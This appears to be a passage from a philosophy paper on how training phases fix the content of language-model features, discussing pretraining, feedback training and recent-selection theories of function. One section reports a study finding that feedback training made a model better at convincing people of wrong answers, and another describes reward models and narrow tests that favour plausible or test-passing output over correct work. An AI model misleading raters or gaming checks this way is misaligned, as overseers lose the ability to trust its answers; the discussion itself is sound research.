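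RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th main direction. With four directions and equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 70% of the variation and the others have 10% each, it falls to about 2.6. Their other measure, α-ReQ, is the rate at which the variation shrinks from the largest direction to the smallest, and it usually moves the opposite way to RankMe.

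The loss fell fairly steadily throughout pretraining, but the geometry changed direction twice. In a short *warmup* phase, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. In the *entropy-seeking* phase, the activations spread out again, and RankMe grew two to three times larger. In the *compression-seeking* phase, the variation was again concentrated in the strongest directions. The intermediate layers followed the same pattern.

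The models gained different abilities in these phases. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest matching string of words in the training data and counts what follows it. Agreement between the two improved as the activations spread out, peaked late in that phase and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during compression. This suggests that the models first learned word patterns over short stretches of text, and only later learned to use longer passages.

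They also reproduced the sequence in a toy model, where compression occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. Compression also disappeared when they replaced the usual loss with squared error. So the phases may result from the training signal and the statistics of text, which would make them less arbitrary than a developer's budget.

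Representations can keep changing after these phases. With more pretraining, OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression, and changes also occurred after pretraining. In an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama, supervised fine-tuning increased RankMe, as did training on pairs of better and worse answers, while reinforcement learning on checkable problems reduced it. After that reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition mathematics with 16 attempts at each problem but worse with 256, perhaps because its attempts had become less varied.

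It is also hard to infer the content of any one feature from these measures. RankMe describes the activations as a whole, and Li and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational. In Pythia-1B, keeping only the ten strongest directions cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 84% to 23%, whereas removing those ten left it at about 85%. A feature that matters may therefore contribute very little to the overall spread. And if a dog feature first responded to short phrases such as "guide dog" and later to whole descriptions, we would have to ask which phase of pretraining fixed its content.

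A separate abstract of the same study, listed under Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), identifies one possible boundary. The best moment to begin supervised fine-tuning came as the model left its first compression-seeking phase, well before it performed best on factual questions. This is when the model is easiest to adapt, but we would need a reason to think its content becomes fixed at the same moment. If it did, the model would gain much of its factual knowledge only afterwards, which isn't absurd, since people learn facts about dogs after learning what dogs are.

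The functional argument implies a different stopping point. If weights get their functions by reducing the loss, features should stop acquiring functions when changes to them no longer reduce it. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, found something like this in small networks that turn sentences into formal expressions. Across 100 training runs, networks with more clearly separated representations of parts of speech had a lower loss between steps 100 and 600, with a correlation as strong as −0.71. The correlation disappeared as the loss approached its floor, although the representations kept changing for thousands of steps. In a large language model, however, the loss usually keeps falling for as long as training continues. In Bayazit and colleagues' study, OLMo-1B's accuracy on verb agreement levelled off at around 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing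 up to 3 trillion.

### Critical periods and overtraining

Animals have critical periods, during which a temporary lack of normal experience can cause permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered for its first few months may never see properly with that eye. If neural networks had such periods, their training would have a boundary that no developer chose.

In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported something similar in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred the pictures at the start of training and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted for more than the first few dozen passes through the data, the network never fully recovered, no matter how long it trained afterwards. Turning the pictures upside down at the start did no lasting harm. A measure of how much the network's output depended on its weights rose quickly at first and then fell, and they interpreted the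 fall as a loss of plasticity. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods even in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

The results for language are less encouraging. In a 2025 paper, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained language models on one language and introduced a second at different times. Models that started the second language late didn't have the difficulty that adult human learners have. When training on the first language stopped, the models tended to forget it, whereas human adults mostly keep theirs. The researchers could produce a critical period only by adding a penalty partway through training that discouraged changes to the weights.

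A clear critical period would show that certain features can't form properly after a certain time, but not that features already formed must keep the content they had then. For example, a kitten that grows up with good eyesight can still learn to treat a new animal as prey.

Longer pretraining makes some models harder to fine-tune, which might look like a learning period ending. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before tuning, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower at following instructions and was also worse at reasoning and answering questions. They didn't find this decline in OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

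To see why, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its text prediction. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights) also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Longer pretraining therefore seems to make the weights more fragile, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if it fixed the features in place. Smaller updates avoid much of the damage but leave the model less able to adapt.

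This experiment also shows how easily developers can move the end of pretraining. Springer and colleagues scheduled the learning rate to fall to zero at the end of each run, whether that came after 4 billion tokens or 128 billion, so each model's weights settled when the researchers had planned.

### Likely text and true text

Even if we accept a somewhat arbitrary end to learning, the training signal may be a problem. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to find plausible continuations. Suppose most writers in the training data call hyenas wild dogs, though hyenas are more closely related to cats. A model that completes "a hyena is a kind of wild" with "dog" gets a lower loss than one whose prediction reflects the correct classification.

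They reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, much as evolution could favour accurate perception in animals because it helps them reproduce. Jin and Rinard's robot is a good example. But every program in their training set was correct, so the likely continuation was also the right one, and the experiment can't show what happens when the likely continuation is wrong.

The hyena case may be less damaging to this view than it looks. If writers call hyenas dogs but describe them laughing, crushing bones and living in clans led by females, the model can predict better with a separate hyena feature. The mistake is then a false association in the weights between two features with sensible contents. The case is harder if the writers can't tell the animals apart and their descriptions don't distinguish them. D would then reduce the loss on text about both animals, and its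 content would include hyenas on the pretraining view. A defender could accept this, because a child in that community would probably learn an equally broad concept.

It is also unclear whether D represents dogs or only text about dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that dogs cause the text, which causes the activations, so a causal chain runs from the animal to the feature. This shows that D could be about dogs, but not that it is about dogs rather than the text. The loss can't determine which, because it depends only on text. Some philosophers therefore look for a training signal that depends on how the world is, and feedback on a model's answers sometimes does.

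### A corpus with errors in it

Dretske's original definition of information makes the problem harder, because it requires P(dog | D) = 1 during learning. No realistic collection of documents would satisfy this. Some writers mistake foxes for dogs, and others use "dog" to mean a sausage. If D fires a million times in pretraining and one in a thousand of those passages is misleading, there are a thousand exceptions. No part of pretraining could serve as a learning period without exceptions, because clear and misleading passages are mixed throughout.

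Dretske could treat accurate writing as a background condition, as he treats sound wiring in a fuel gauge. But a working gauge does have sound wiring, whereas some of the pretraining text is inaccurate. If we discount the inaccurate passages because they are wrong about dogs, we rely on the content we are trying to explain.

Another option, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention, is to require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. This requirement is too weak. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of passages and foxes in 0.1%, but when D fires, dogs appear in 95% and foxes in 5%. Dogs are then 95 times likelier and foxes 50 times likelier, so D would carry information about both.

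Features also fire to different degrees. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to that bridge, but Beckmann and Queloz note that it might respond weakly to similar bridges. We could say that D "occurs" only when it fires above some threshold, and a high enough threshold would remove many exceptions. But somebody would have to choose the threshold, and a vivid passage by a confused author could still push D above it.

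The account based on lower loss avoids the problem because dogs can explain why D survived training even if a thousand passages were misleading. Rupert's version did the same for the farmhand.

### Origins and present content

Someone might doubt that pretraining could create content, since it starts with nothing that has any. Fodor argued that we acquire a new concept only by testing hypotheses. To test whether something is a dog, a learner must already be able to represent dogs, so most of our concepts would have to be innate. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, argues that Fodor assumed the contents of earlier representations must explain how a new one develops.

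Shea's main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into pronunciation. Before training, the activity of its middle layer correlated with many properties of the letters, as almost anything does, but represented none of them. After training, the activity fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later processing used the distinction to choose the right sounds. Nobody had defined a vowel for the network in terms of anything it already represented. Training had used mere correlations to build a new representation, and Shea argues that it counts as new on two quite different theories of content, one of them Fodor's.

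This helps the pretraining view, because it explains how a network with random weights could acquire a dog feature without any earlier content to build it from. But it also separates how a representation arose from what it means, and Shea's other example makes that separation awkward for the view that pretraining ultimately settles content.

Newborn babies tend to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This gives a second system in the brain plenty of faces to learn from, and eventually the child can recognise a particular person, John. The early tendency helped to produce the representation of John but plays no part in how it works once it has developed, so it would be a mistake to infer the representation's content from that tendency. Pretraining could play the same role for some of the features of a finished model, by supplying material from which later training makes something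 with a different content.

A defender can reply that most later training doesn't do this. If fine-tuning leaves D responding to the same passages and affecting later layers in the same way, it is natural to say that D still means what it did before. But on this reply, the content D gets from pretraining is only a default, which later training could change by giving D a different job.

On Shea's preferred theory of content, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains why the system was trained to behave as it does. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to flag any member of the dog family in reports from a nature reserve, and D, which already fires on both foxes and dogs, comes to control the flag. Pretraining explains why D existed and fired on foxes, but not why it now controls the flag. D's correlation with foxes is part of the reason it controls the flag.

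## The view that training on feedback fixes content about the world

If most writers call hyenas wild dogs, pretraining will never penalise a model for doing the same, but a person who checks the model's answers might. Some philosophers therefore think that training on feedback gives a language model a standard of success that pretraining usually doesn't, one that concerns animals and cities and not only text about them.

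On this view, pretraining could supply nearly all of a model's features, but whether those features can be wrong about the world would depend on why later training encouraged some answers and discouraged others. The view relies on Nicholas Shea's theory of success. His theory of content also determined what D represented in the nature-reserve example.

### What makes an outcome a success

Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, most of which are flies. If a frog catches a speck of soot instead, it has done what it is disposed to do, so in what sense has it failed?

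Shea's answer, from his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, depends on why frogs snap at small black things. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that frogs still do this because those things have tended to be flies, or at least nutritious. Their size and color don't explain why the habit lasted, so snapping at soot is a failure.

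On this view, the *stabilisation account*, a system's task, and so its standard of success, comes from the outcomes that caused the system to keep its dispositions. Shea describes three ways this can happen: natural selection can preserve a disposition in a population, a disposition can persist by helping the individual that has it survive, and an individual can learn from feedback.

The account resembles Dretske's explanation of the rat and its lever, but it is clearer about which events count. Williams says an outcome can count by helping to create a disposition or by reinforcing an existing one, so rewards that only maintain the rat's habit count too. The account also doesn't need to specify when learning ends. If a fox sets off D in a model whose weights no longer change, what follows can't affect the model's dispositions, so it can't help set the model's task.

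The processes that fix content may continue after release, however. Suppose an operator keeps one model in service because customers like its answers, and retires another because they don't. The first model's answers have helped it to persist, which looks like the second of Shea's three processes. It would be odd if customers' preferences helped to fix what a model's features mean, but the account doesn't obviously rule it out.

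### When Poland moves its capital

Williams applies the account to language models by asking what each kind of training responds to. Pretraining preserves a disposition to produce probable text, whether or not the text is true. But in training on human feedback, developers may ask raters to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that this training preserves some dispositions because the answers they produced were true or otherwise appropriate.

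His example is a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and few people hear about it for a while. Most people still finish the sentence "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model, since nobody has retrained it.

For a purely pretrained model, this answer is still a success because it gives a low loss. Suppose 97 out of 100 people write "Warsaw" and three write "Kraków". A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has an average loss of about 0.13. A model with up-to-date geography that reversed the probabilities would have an average loss of about 3.40. Training on this text would push the second model towards the false answer.

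If developers have also trained a model on feedback about truth, its answers to factual questions are supposed to match the facts. The facts have changed, so "Warsaw" is now a failure for that model. Once the news spreads and most people write "Kraków", "Warsaw" also becomes a failure for the purely pretrained model, but only because what people write has changed.

It isn't obvious why the standard should be what is true now rather than what was true during training. If training took place in 2025, every true answer that raters rewarded was true in 2025. Their rewards therefore fit "give the answer that was true in 2025" as well as "give the true answer", and by the 2025 standard "Warsaw" is still a success even if Poland has since moved its capital. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to a task. The kind of counterfactual that troubled Dretske helps here. If Poland had moved its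 capital halfway through training, and the raters had known, they would have started to reward "Kraków", so the rewards depended on whether an answer was true when the model gave it.

The mistake about Warsaw also differs from the mistake about the fox. The model correctly recognized that the question is about Poland, but its weights contain an outdated association. The Warsaw example shows how an answer can be wrong about the world, but doesn't yet show what makes a feature wrong when it fires.

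### Immediate and ultimate functions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of function. A language model's immediate, or "proximate", function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, a court interpreter's immediate job is to choose the next word, but she has failed if her fluent sentences misreport the witness.

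They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history that gives it the function of doing so. They think language models can meet the first condition through text, much as people learn about uranium from others. The second condition is harder to meet, because success at next-token prediction depends only on tokens.

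Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on feedback to explain how a language model's representations could be about the world. The people who rank a model's responses typically use criteria that include truthfulness, so the training depends partly on whether the responses match reality. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, which it fails to perform when it produces a false one.

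The model can have this function without being very reliable. Prey animals often flee when there is no predator, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, and we still take them to represent predators. Similarly, a model that often gets capitals wrong could have states whose function is to track capitals.

The original 2023 abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* made the claim for "certain" language models, particularly those trained with human feedback. The abstract of the version published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026 argues more generally that language models can meet both conditions. But in a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the appeal to fine-tuning their most straightforward argument. They claim only "more tentatively" that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself, most plausibly in domains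 with formal rules, such as board games.

Their exception for games draws on research with Othello. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves from written game records, without showing it a board, and found that they could recover the position from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered the activations to change the recorded owner of a disc, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended this work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and very similar features for it.

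On the stabilisation account, training plausibly kept these features because they tracked the position. Tracking the position lets a network predict moves in games it has never seen, which it couldn't do by only memorising game records.

However, the Othello example avoids the difficulty in the case of Warsaw, because a complete and accurate record of a game determines the position, so the text and the facts can't differ. Much of the training data in this research consisted of computer-generated games with no physical board. Records of real games with some copying errors would be a better test. If someone wrote down the wrong square for one move, the later moves would still depend on the discs on the board. A network that inferred the real position from those later moves would predict the rest of the game better than one that relied on the record. Its features would then have survived partly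 because they tracked the board where the text was wrong.

Ordinary text sometimes works like this too, as when writers call hyenas dogs but describe them accurately. But a journalist who wrongly believes that Warsaw is still the capital may write a whole article consistent with the mistake. Nothing in the article would then reveal the truth, so feedback from someone who knows better could help.

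### True answers and approved answers

A rater can reward an answer only if it seems true to her. In Williams's example, most people haven't heard that the capital has moved, so most raters would approve of "Warsaw". If the model's task is to give answers that raters approve of, "Warsaw" is a success. It counts as a failure only if we judge the answer by its truth, but the training signal was approval.

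Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 questions and have true beliefs about 950 of them. Rewards then match the truth 950 times, but they match what the raters believe all 1,000 times. Truth makes no further difference once we know what a rater believes:

P(reward | rater believes it, it is true) = P(reward | rater believes it, it is false)

The farmhand example doesn't help here as it did against Fodor. The farmhand got no milk from a horse, but a model does get rewarded for a convincing falsehood.

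*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that feedback training made a model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks it was given. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about a long text and by about 18% on programming problems. The training improved the model if its task was to win approval, but if its task was to tell the truth, the training made it worse in a way that its raters were less likely to notice.

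I think the best reply is that animals learn in a similar way. Food reinforces a rat's lever pressing through signals in its brain, and a drug can produce some of the same signals without any food. We still say that the rat presses the lever to get food, because evolution preserved this signaling system for what it helped animals obtain. Similarly, developers may use raters' approval because what raters approve is usually true, and they may retrain raters or discard ratings when they find mistakes. Truth would then help explain why the model's dispositions lasted, even though each reward depended on approval.

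This reply depends on what developers do. If they keep a rating procedure because it produces answers that customers like, truth explains much less. A model might then have the task of being accurate about arithmetic, where its developers corrected the raters carefully, but only the task of sounding plausible about medieval trade. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the more radical possibility that, because a model's training is so different from ours, its representations may track things that matter for reward without dividing the world up as we do. For example, a feature might respond to claims that a hurried non-specialist would accept, which is a real category that we have no word for.

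#### What stands between the rater and the weights

In the usual method, most rewards come from the *reward model* rather than from people. This second network is trained on raters' choices and scores far more responses than they could read. Suppose it has learned that raters tend to like long answers. If it gives 1.7 to a short true answer and 2.0 to a long false one, training favours the false answer even though no rater preferred it.

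The false answer got a higher score because it was long, though we could still trace the reward model's general behaviour back to people who were trying to judge truth. Williams treats the reward model as a proxy for the raters, which is reasonable where its scores match their judgments. Where they don't match, high scores still changed the language model's dispositions, and anyone who wants to keep truth as the standard has to explain why we should discount those scores.

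Some methods have no separate reward model. In *direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the training program works directly from pairs of responses in which raters preferred A to B. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a response, p₀ is the probability it gave at the start, β is a setting the developers choose, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1, and A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while B's falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.35.

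This removes one source of error, since a scoring network can no longer add its own bias towards long answers. Raters who like long answers can still cause the same problem, and the formula has no term for truth. The method also raises a question for Shea's stabilisation account, which concerns the outcomes of a system's own behaviour. Developers often use pairs of responses written earlier, sometimes by a different model, so the model being trained may be learning from another model's successes. Perhaps that is close enough to feedback on its own behaviour, as when one rat learns by watching another, but it isn't quite the same.

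#### Checks that don't depend on opinion

Automatic checks of sums and code provide a firmer standard. Code that crashes scores nothing, however impressive it looks, so training reinforces something fairly close to success at the task itself.

The checks can still differ from what the developers want. Suppose the tests for a sorting program only include lists of fewer than ten items. A program that fails on longer lists can pass every test, so we can't tell from the record whether the model's task was to sort lists or to sort short ones. A solution to a math problem can also reach the right number by bad reasoning. Developers can reduce these gaps by adding more tests, and the results don't depend on how persuasive an answer is.

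The bigger limitation is that these checks cover a narrow range of subjects. They give a model a standard for numbers, proofs and programs, where the question of how text connects with the world is least pressing. No program can establish what the capital of Poland is, or whether an animal trotting out of a hedge was a fox, without using a record that somebody wrote. For most of what people ask about, feedback still depends on human judgement at some point.

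### From answers to features

Even if feedback gives a model the task of naming animals correctly, it doesn't follow that D is about dogs. Suppose a vague description of a fox activates D, the model answers "dog", and the scorer gives it zero. Training could correct this in at least two ways. It could change the earlier weights so that such descriptions no longer activate D, which would make D a better indicator of dogs. Or it could leave D responding to both animals and change the later weights, so that D leads to "dog" only when nothing else in the description suggests a fox. Both changes produce the same answers and scores. In the second case, it seems more natural to say that D represents dogs-or-foxes and that later processing distinguishes the two.

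The standard for answers therefore limits what features could mean, but we have to look inside the model to see how it meets that standard. Williams does this for *structural correspondences*, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. In the rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their joint activity works rather like a map. A match gives a state its content only if the system uses the match and the match explains the system's success. These conditions are needed because matches are very common. Distances in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids, but nobody thinks the frog represents asteroids.

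An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick suggests how a language model might use such a relation. When a model answered questions about capitals, certain layers added nearly the same set of numbers to the activations each time, which changed "Poland" into "Warsaw", for example. The researchers added those numbers in other contexts, which moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

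Even if the model relies on this relation, we don't know whether the relation matches real capitals or just words that tend to occur together, since Warsaw is Poland's capital and the two names also often occur together. The training task doesn't settle the matter, because a purely pretrained model might use real geography to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and adjust its answer. Conversely, a model trained on feedback might get most capitals right from word statistics.

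Williams proposes a test that uses countries whose names occur more often with another city than with their capital. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the activations in some layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely and, in a separate run, to match the word statistics more closely. The change that improved the model's performance more would indicate which match the model had been using. Weakening that match should also reduce performance more than weakening the other one.

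Performance has to mean success by the standard that the model's training set. For a purely pretrained model, that is how well it predicts text, and for a model trained on feedback about truth, it is how often its answers are true. These invented results show how much this can matter:

| Adjustment to the activations | Loss on ordinary text | True answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 80 |
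| Closer match to real capitals | 1.02 | 90 |
| Closer match to word statistics | 0.95 | 76 |

The results suggest that the model uses word statistics if its task is to predict text, but that it uses the facts about capitals if its task is to tell the truth. Williams accepts that the two standards could lead to different verdicts. But then we can't use the test to find out which standard a model has, because we need to know the standard before we can interpret the results.

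The strengthening half of the test also seems too easy to pass. If we push the activations for Australia towards those for Canberra, and later layers use them to choose a city, the model will give more true answers even if it previously relied on word statistics. Weakening the match to real capitals is more informative, because it removes something the model might have depended on.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 on two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying which country a city was in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true,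 although the relevant standard was how probable they were, since neither model had trained on human feedback. The researchers also didn't make a comparable change to how well the activations matched word statistics. The results show that something in those directions affects the answers, but not that the models used it because it matched the map.

Features that feedback never changes pose a further difficulty for this view. In the method that compares eight attempts with their average score, a question that the model answers correctly all eight times produces no reward or penalty, because every attempt is average. So where D already helps the model name dogs perfectly, feedback on those questions does not change D. A defender can reply that feedback still maintained D, since it would have changed D if the answers had been wrong. But if pretraining gave D only the job of predicting text about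 dogs, this reply implies that D could come to be about dogs themselves during a training run that did not change it.

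## The view that content follows the most recent learning

Pretraining creates most of a model's features, and later training gives some of them new uses. One response is to let each phase fix content in turn, rather than look for a single phase that does. On this view, what a representation is about depends on whatever has recently kept it in place. Further training could always change that content, so nobody would have to specify when learning ends.

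The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. Some biologists think that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and that flight came later. If a trait's function were whatever natural selection first favoured it for, a gull's wing feathers would be for warmth, not flying. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, avoids this by basing a trait's function only on why it has lasted in recent generations, not on why it first became established. His 1994 paper develops this proposal as the "modern history" theory, which says roughly that a trait has the function F if it exists now partly because recent natural selection favoured earlier traits of the same kind for doing F.

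Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, reviews the reasons for considering only recent selection. Early selection is hard to find out about, and it may have favoured an effect other than the trait's present function. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, for example, and the organs that some eels use to stun prey may once have only detected it. Biologists also distinguish between what a trait is for and how it evolved. Paul Griffiths, who proposed a similar theory, pointed out that traits that are now useless usually had a use once, so if early selection determined function, the eyes of a sightless cave animal would still be for seeing.

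Not knowing the distant past is less of a problem with language models, because saved checkpoints make early training nearly as easy to study as late training. But a feature's first function can still be the wrong basis for deciding what it represents now. If a direction in the activations first lowered the loss by helping to complete "hot dog", and only much later by tracking animals, we wouldn't want to conclude that it still represents sausages.

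Natural selection works through reproduction, however, and a model's features don't reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can get a function without reproducing, from whatever it did that made it persist better than its rivals in a population. His main example is the connections between neurons. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes doesn't have this effect, so disuse alone can't explain the lost connections. The surviving connections outcompeted them, and Garson holds that the survivors gained a new function, which is to do whatever allowed them to survive.

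Garson's theory requires competition. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but being hard isn't their function. According to Garson, this is because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's, so the rocks don't form a population. Reinforcement fine-tuning meets this requirement fairly easily. When each attempt is weighted by how far it scores above or below the average, the weights sum to zero, so one kind of attempt gains exactly what the other loses. In pretraining the competition is less direct. If one feature already predicts "leash" well, little loss remains to strengthen another feature that would also have predicted it.

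Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, explain how this process could produce new content. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One connection in its brain is active when it sees something red, another when it sees something blue, and both make it eat. Only the first leads to food, so the brain keeps that one and eliminates the other. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat, and eating succeeds only if there is something edible. On the most common version of the theory, its activity therefore represents something edible, while on a rival version it represents something red. For the dog feature D, the corresponding question is what had to be present for its effects to succeed on the recent occasions that kept it in place.

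### What a new phase can do to a feature

A new phase of training can confirm the function a feature already has, narrow it or replace it. In the invented case, pretraining kept D because it lowered the loss on passages about dogs. If developers then fine-tune the model on questions about dogs, and D helps the model answer them, D's recent history gives it the same content as its older history. It is still an error when D activates on a vague description of a fox.

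A function could narrow if D had a different past. Suppose that in pretraining D mainly raised the probability of words such as "fur" and "paw", which lowered the loss on passages about foxes as well as dogs. D then left pretraining with the content dog-or-fox. Fine-tuning rewards the model for naming animals correctly, so when D leads to the answer "dog", the model earns a reward only if the animal is a dog. Since only dogs have recently strengthened D's influence on the answer, D's content has narrowed to dog. Firing on a vague description of a fox was correct before fine-tuning but is an error afterwards, even if D fires just as strongly.

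As an example of replacement, suppose a wildlife charity fine-tunes the original model to read residents' reports of animals in their gardens and tick a box when the animal is a fox. Someone has already removed the reports about dogs. D fires on many of the vaguer descriptions of foxes, and training connects it to ticking the box. D's usefulness with foxes is what most recently kept it in place, so D now means fox. If a report about a dog slips through and D causes the model to tick the box, D has misrepresented the dog as a fox.

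That is hard to accept, since D still fires on nearly every dog and only on some foxes. A defender can reply that, on theories of this kind, the full range of a state's causes never determines its content. For instance, the farmhand's state represents cows even though horses also trigger it. But the farmhand had no success with horses, whereas D has had 950,000 successes with dogs. If these no longer count, we need to know how long a success counts toward content.

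### How long is recent?

Godfrey-Smith doesn't define "the recent past". The definition hardly matters for feathers, because birds have been flying for millions of years, but it can change what D means. Suppose D helped with 10,000 fox reports during fine-tuning. If only the last 10,000 times D helped count as recent, D means fox. If the last 20,000 count, half of them involved dogs. If all 960,000 count, about 99% involved dogs.

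Griffiths proposed a less arbitrary measure, which Schwartz describes. The relevant period for a trait is long enough that the trait would have noticeably degenerated if it had been useless, given the population's size and mutation rate. For a model's feature, the equivalent is the amount of training that would wear the feature away if it stopped helping.

A rough calculation suggests that this can be much longer than a fine-tuning run. Many training recipes include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing else acts on a weight, then after t steps the fraction of it that remains is

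(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which are plausible values for pretraining, the weight halves in about 23,000 steps. Fine-tuning often uses a much lower learning rate. With η = 0.00001, halving takes about 693,000 steps, and a run of 2,000 steps removes only 0.2% of the weight. By this measure, the charity's fine-tuning was far too short to make D's successes with dogs irrelevant. D would keep its old function and gain a second one.

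The true period may be much shorter, because fine-tuning also changes weights that D shares with other features, which could damage D faster than decay does. Researchers could measure the period by training a copy of the model on text without animals and testing at intervals whether D still responds to dogs. The period would depend on the learning rate, so developers could prolong a feature's old function by choosing a lower one. Griffiths's measure has the same consequence, odd as it sounds, for species in which mutations are rare.

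### Features that fine-tuning never touches

Suppose developers fine-tune the model only on arithmetic. D never fires during this training, so nothing rewards or penalises its response to dogs. If content requires recent maintenance, and only this run is recent, D no longer means anything. Yet after the training, D still fires when a user mentions a dog and still makes "leash" more likely.

Schwartz raises the same problem in biology. A useful trait may persist without recent selection for its usefulness, either because no worse variants have arisen or because selection favours something else. For example, birds with poorer flight feathers might die of cold in the nest before they ever tried to fly. Most mice produced without Syk, a gene studied for its role in the immune system, died before or just after birth, apparently because blood vessels need the gene to develop. Selection may therefore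 preserve Syk for its role in the embryo, regardless of its role in immunity.

Training could similarly preserve D for reasons that have nothing to do with dogs. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so D may share weights with a feature that matters in arithmetic. Being preserved this way wouldn't make D about arithmetic, because D itself didn't help with the sums.

Schwartz quotes Godfrey-Smith's concession that if traits last mainly through "various kinds of inertia", many claims about their functions will be false. Godfrey-Smith thinks a theory that uses functions to explain why traits exist has to take that risk. Schwartz finds the risk too great, because biologists could then almost never be confident that an organ was a heart. The problem would be worse for language models, because a narrow fine-tuning run leaves out nearly everything a model can discuss.

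Griffiths's version lets some untouched features keep their functions, because it also counts selection that would have occurred if variants had arisen at the expected rate. If the model already names dogs perfectly, for example, D keeps its function because training would have penalised the mistakes caused by changing D. This doesn't preserve D's function in the arithmetic case, because D could have responded to anything without affecting any score.

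Schwartz's own "continuing usefulness" account has two requirements. Selection must have favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must recently have helped its owners to survive and reproduce by doing F. Only the first requirement involves selection. In a model, pretraining could satisfy the first, and recent success in answering questions about dogs could satisfy the second, whether or not it changed any weights. But if "recently" covers only a short period, D would lose its content during the arithmetic run and get it back when somebody asked about a dog.

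The best reply is probably to measure recency separately for each feature. D then gets its content from the last training in which its response to dogs made a difference, or would have made one if D had varied. In the arithmetic run it didn't and wouldn't have, so D keeps the content it had before. This readmits few of the useless leftovers that worried Griffiths, because a direction that no longer affects later processing isn't a feature. But the "recent" events may be long past. If no later phase had anything to do with dogs, the events that fix D's content are in pretraining, so for D this view is no different from the view that pretraining fixes content.

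### Frozen weights

If we measured recency by the calendar and counted only the past year as recent, every feature of a model that had been frozen for a year would lose its content, although nothing in the model had changed. Griffiths's measure avoids this because it depends on how much variation a period allows, so time in which nothing can vary doesn't count. The relevant period reaches as far back into training after a year of use as it did on the day of release. Similarly, nobody thinks that a seed's genes lose their functions while it sits in a seed bank.

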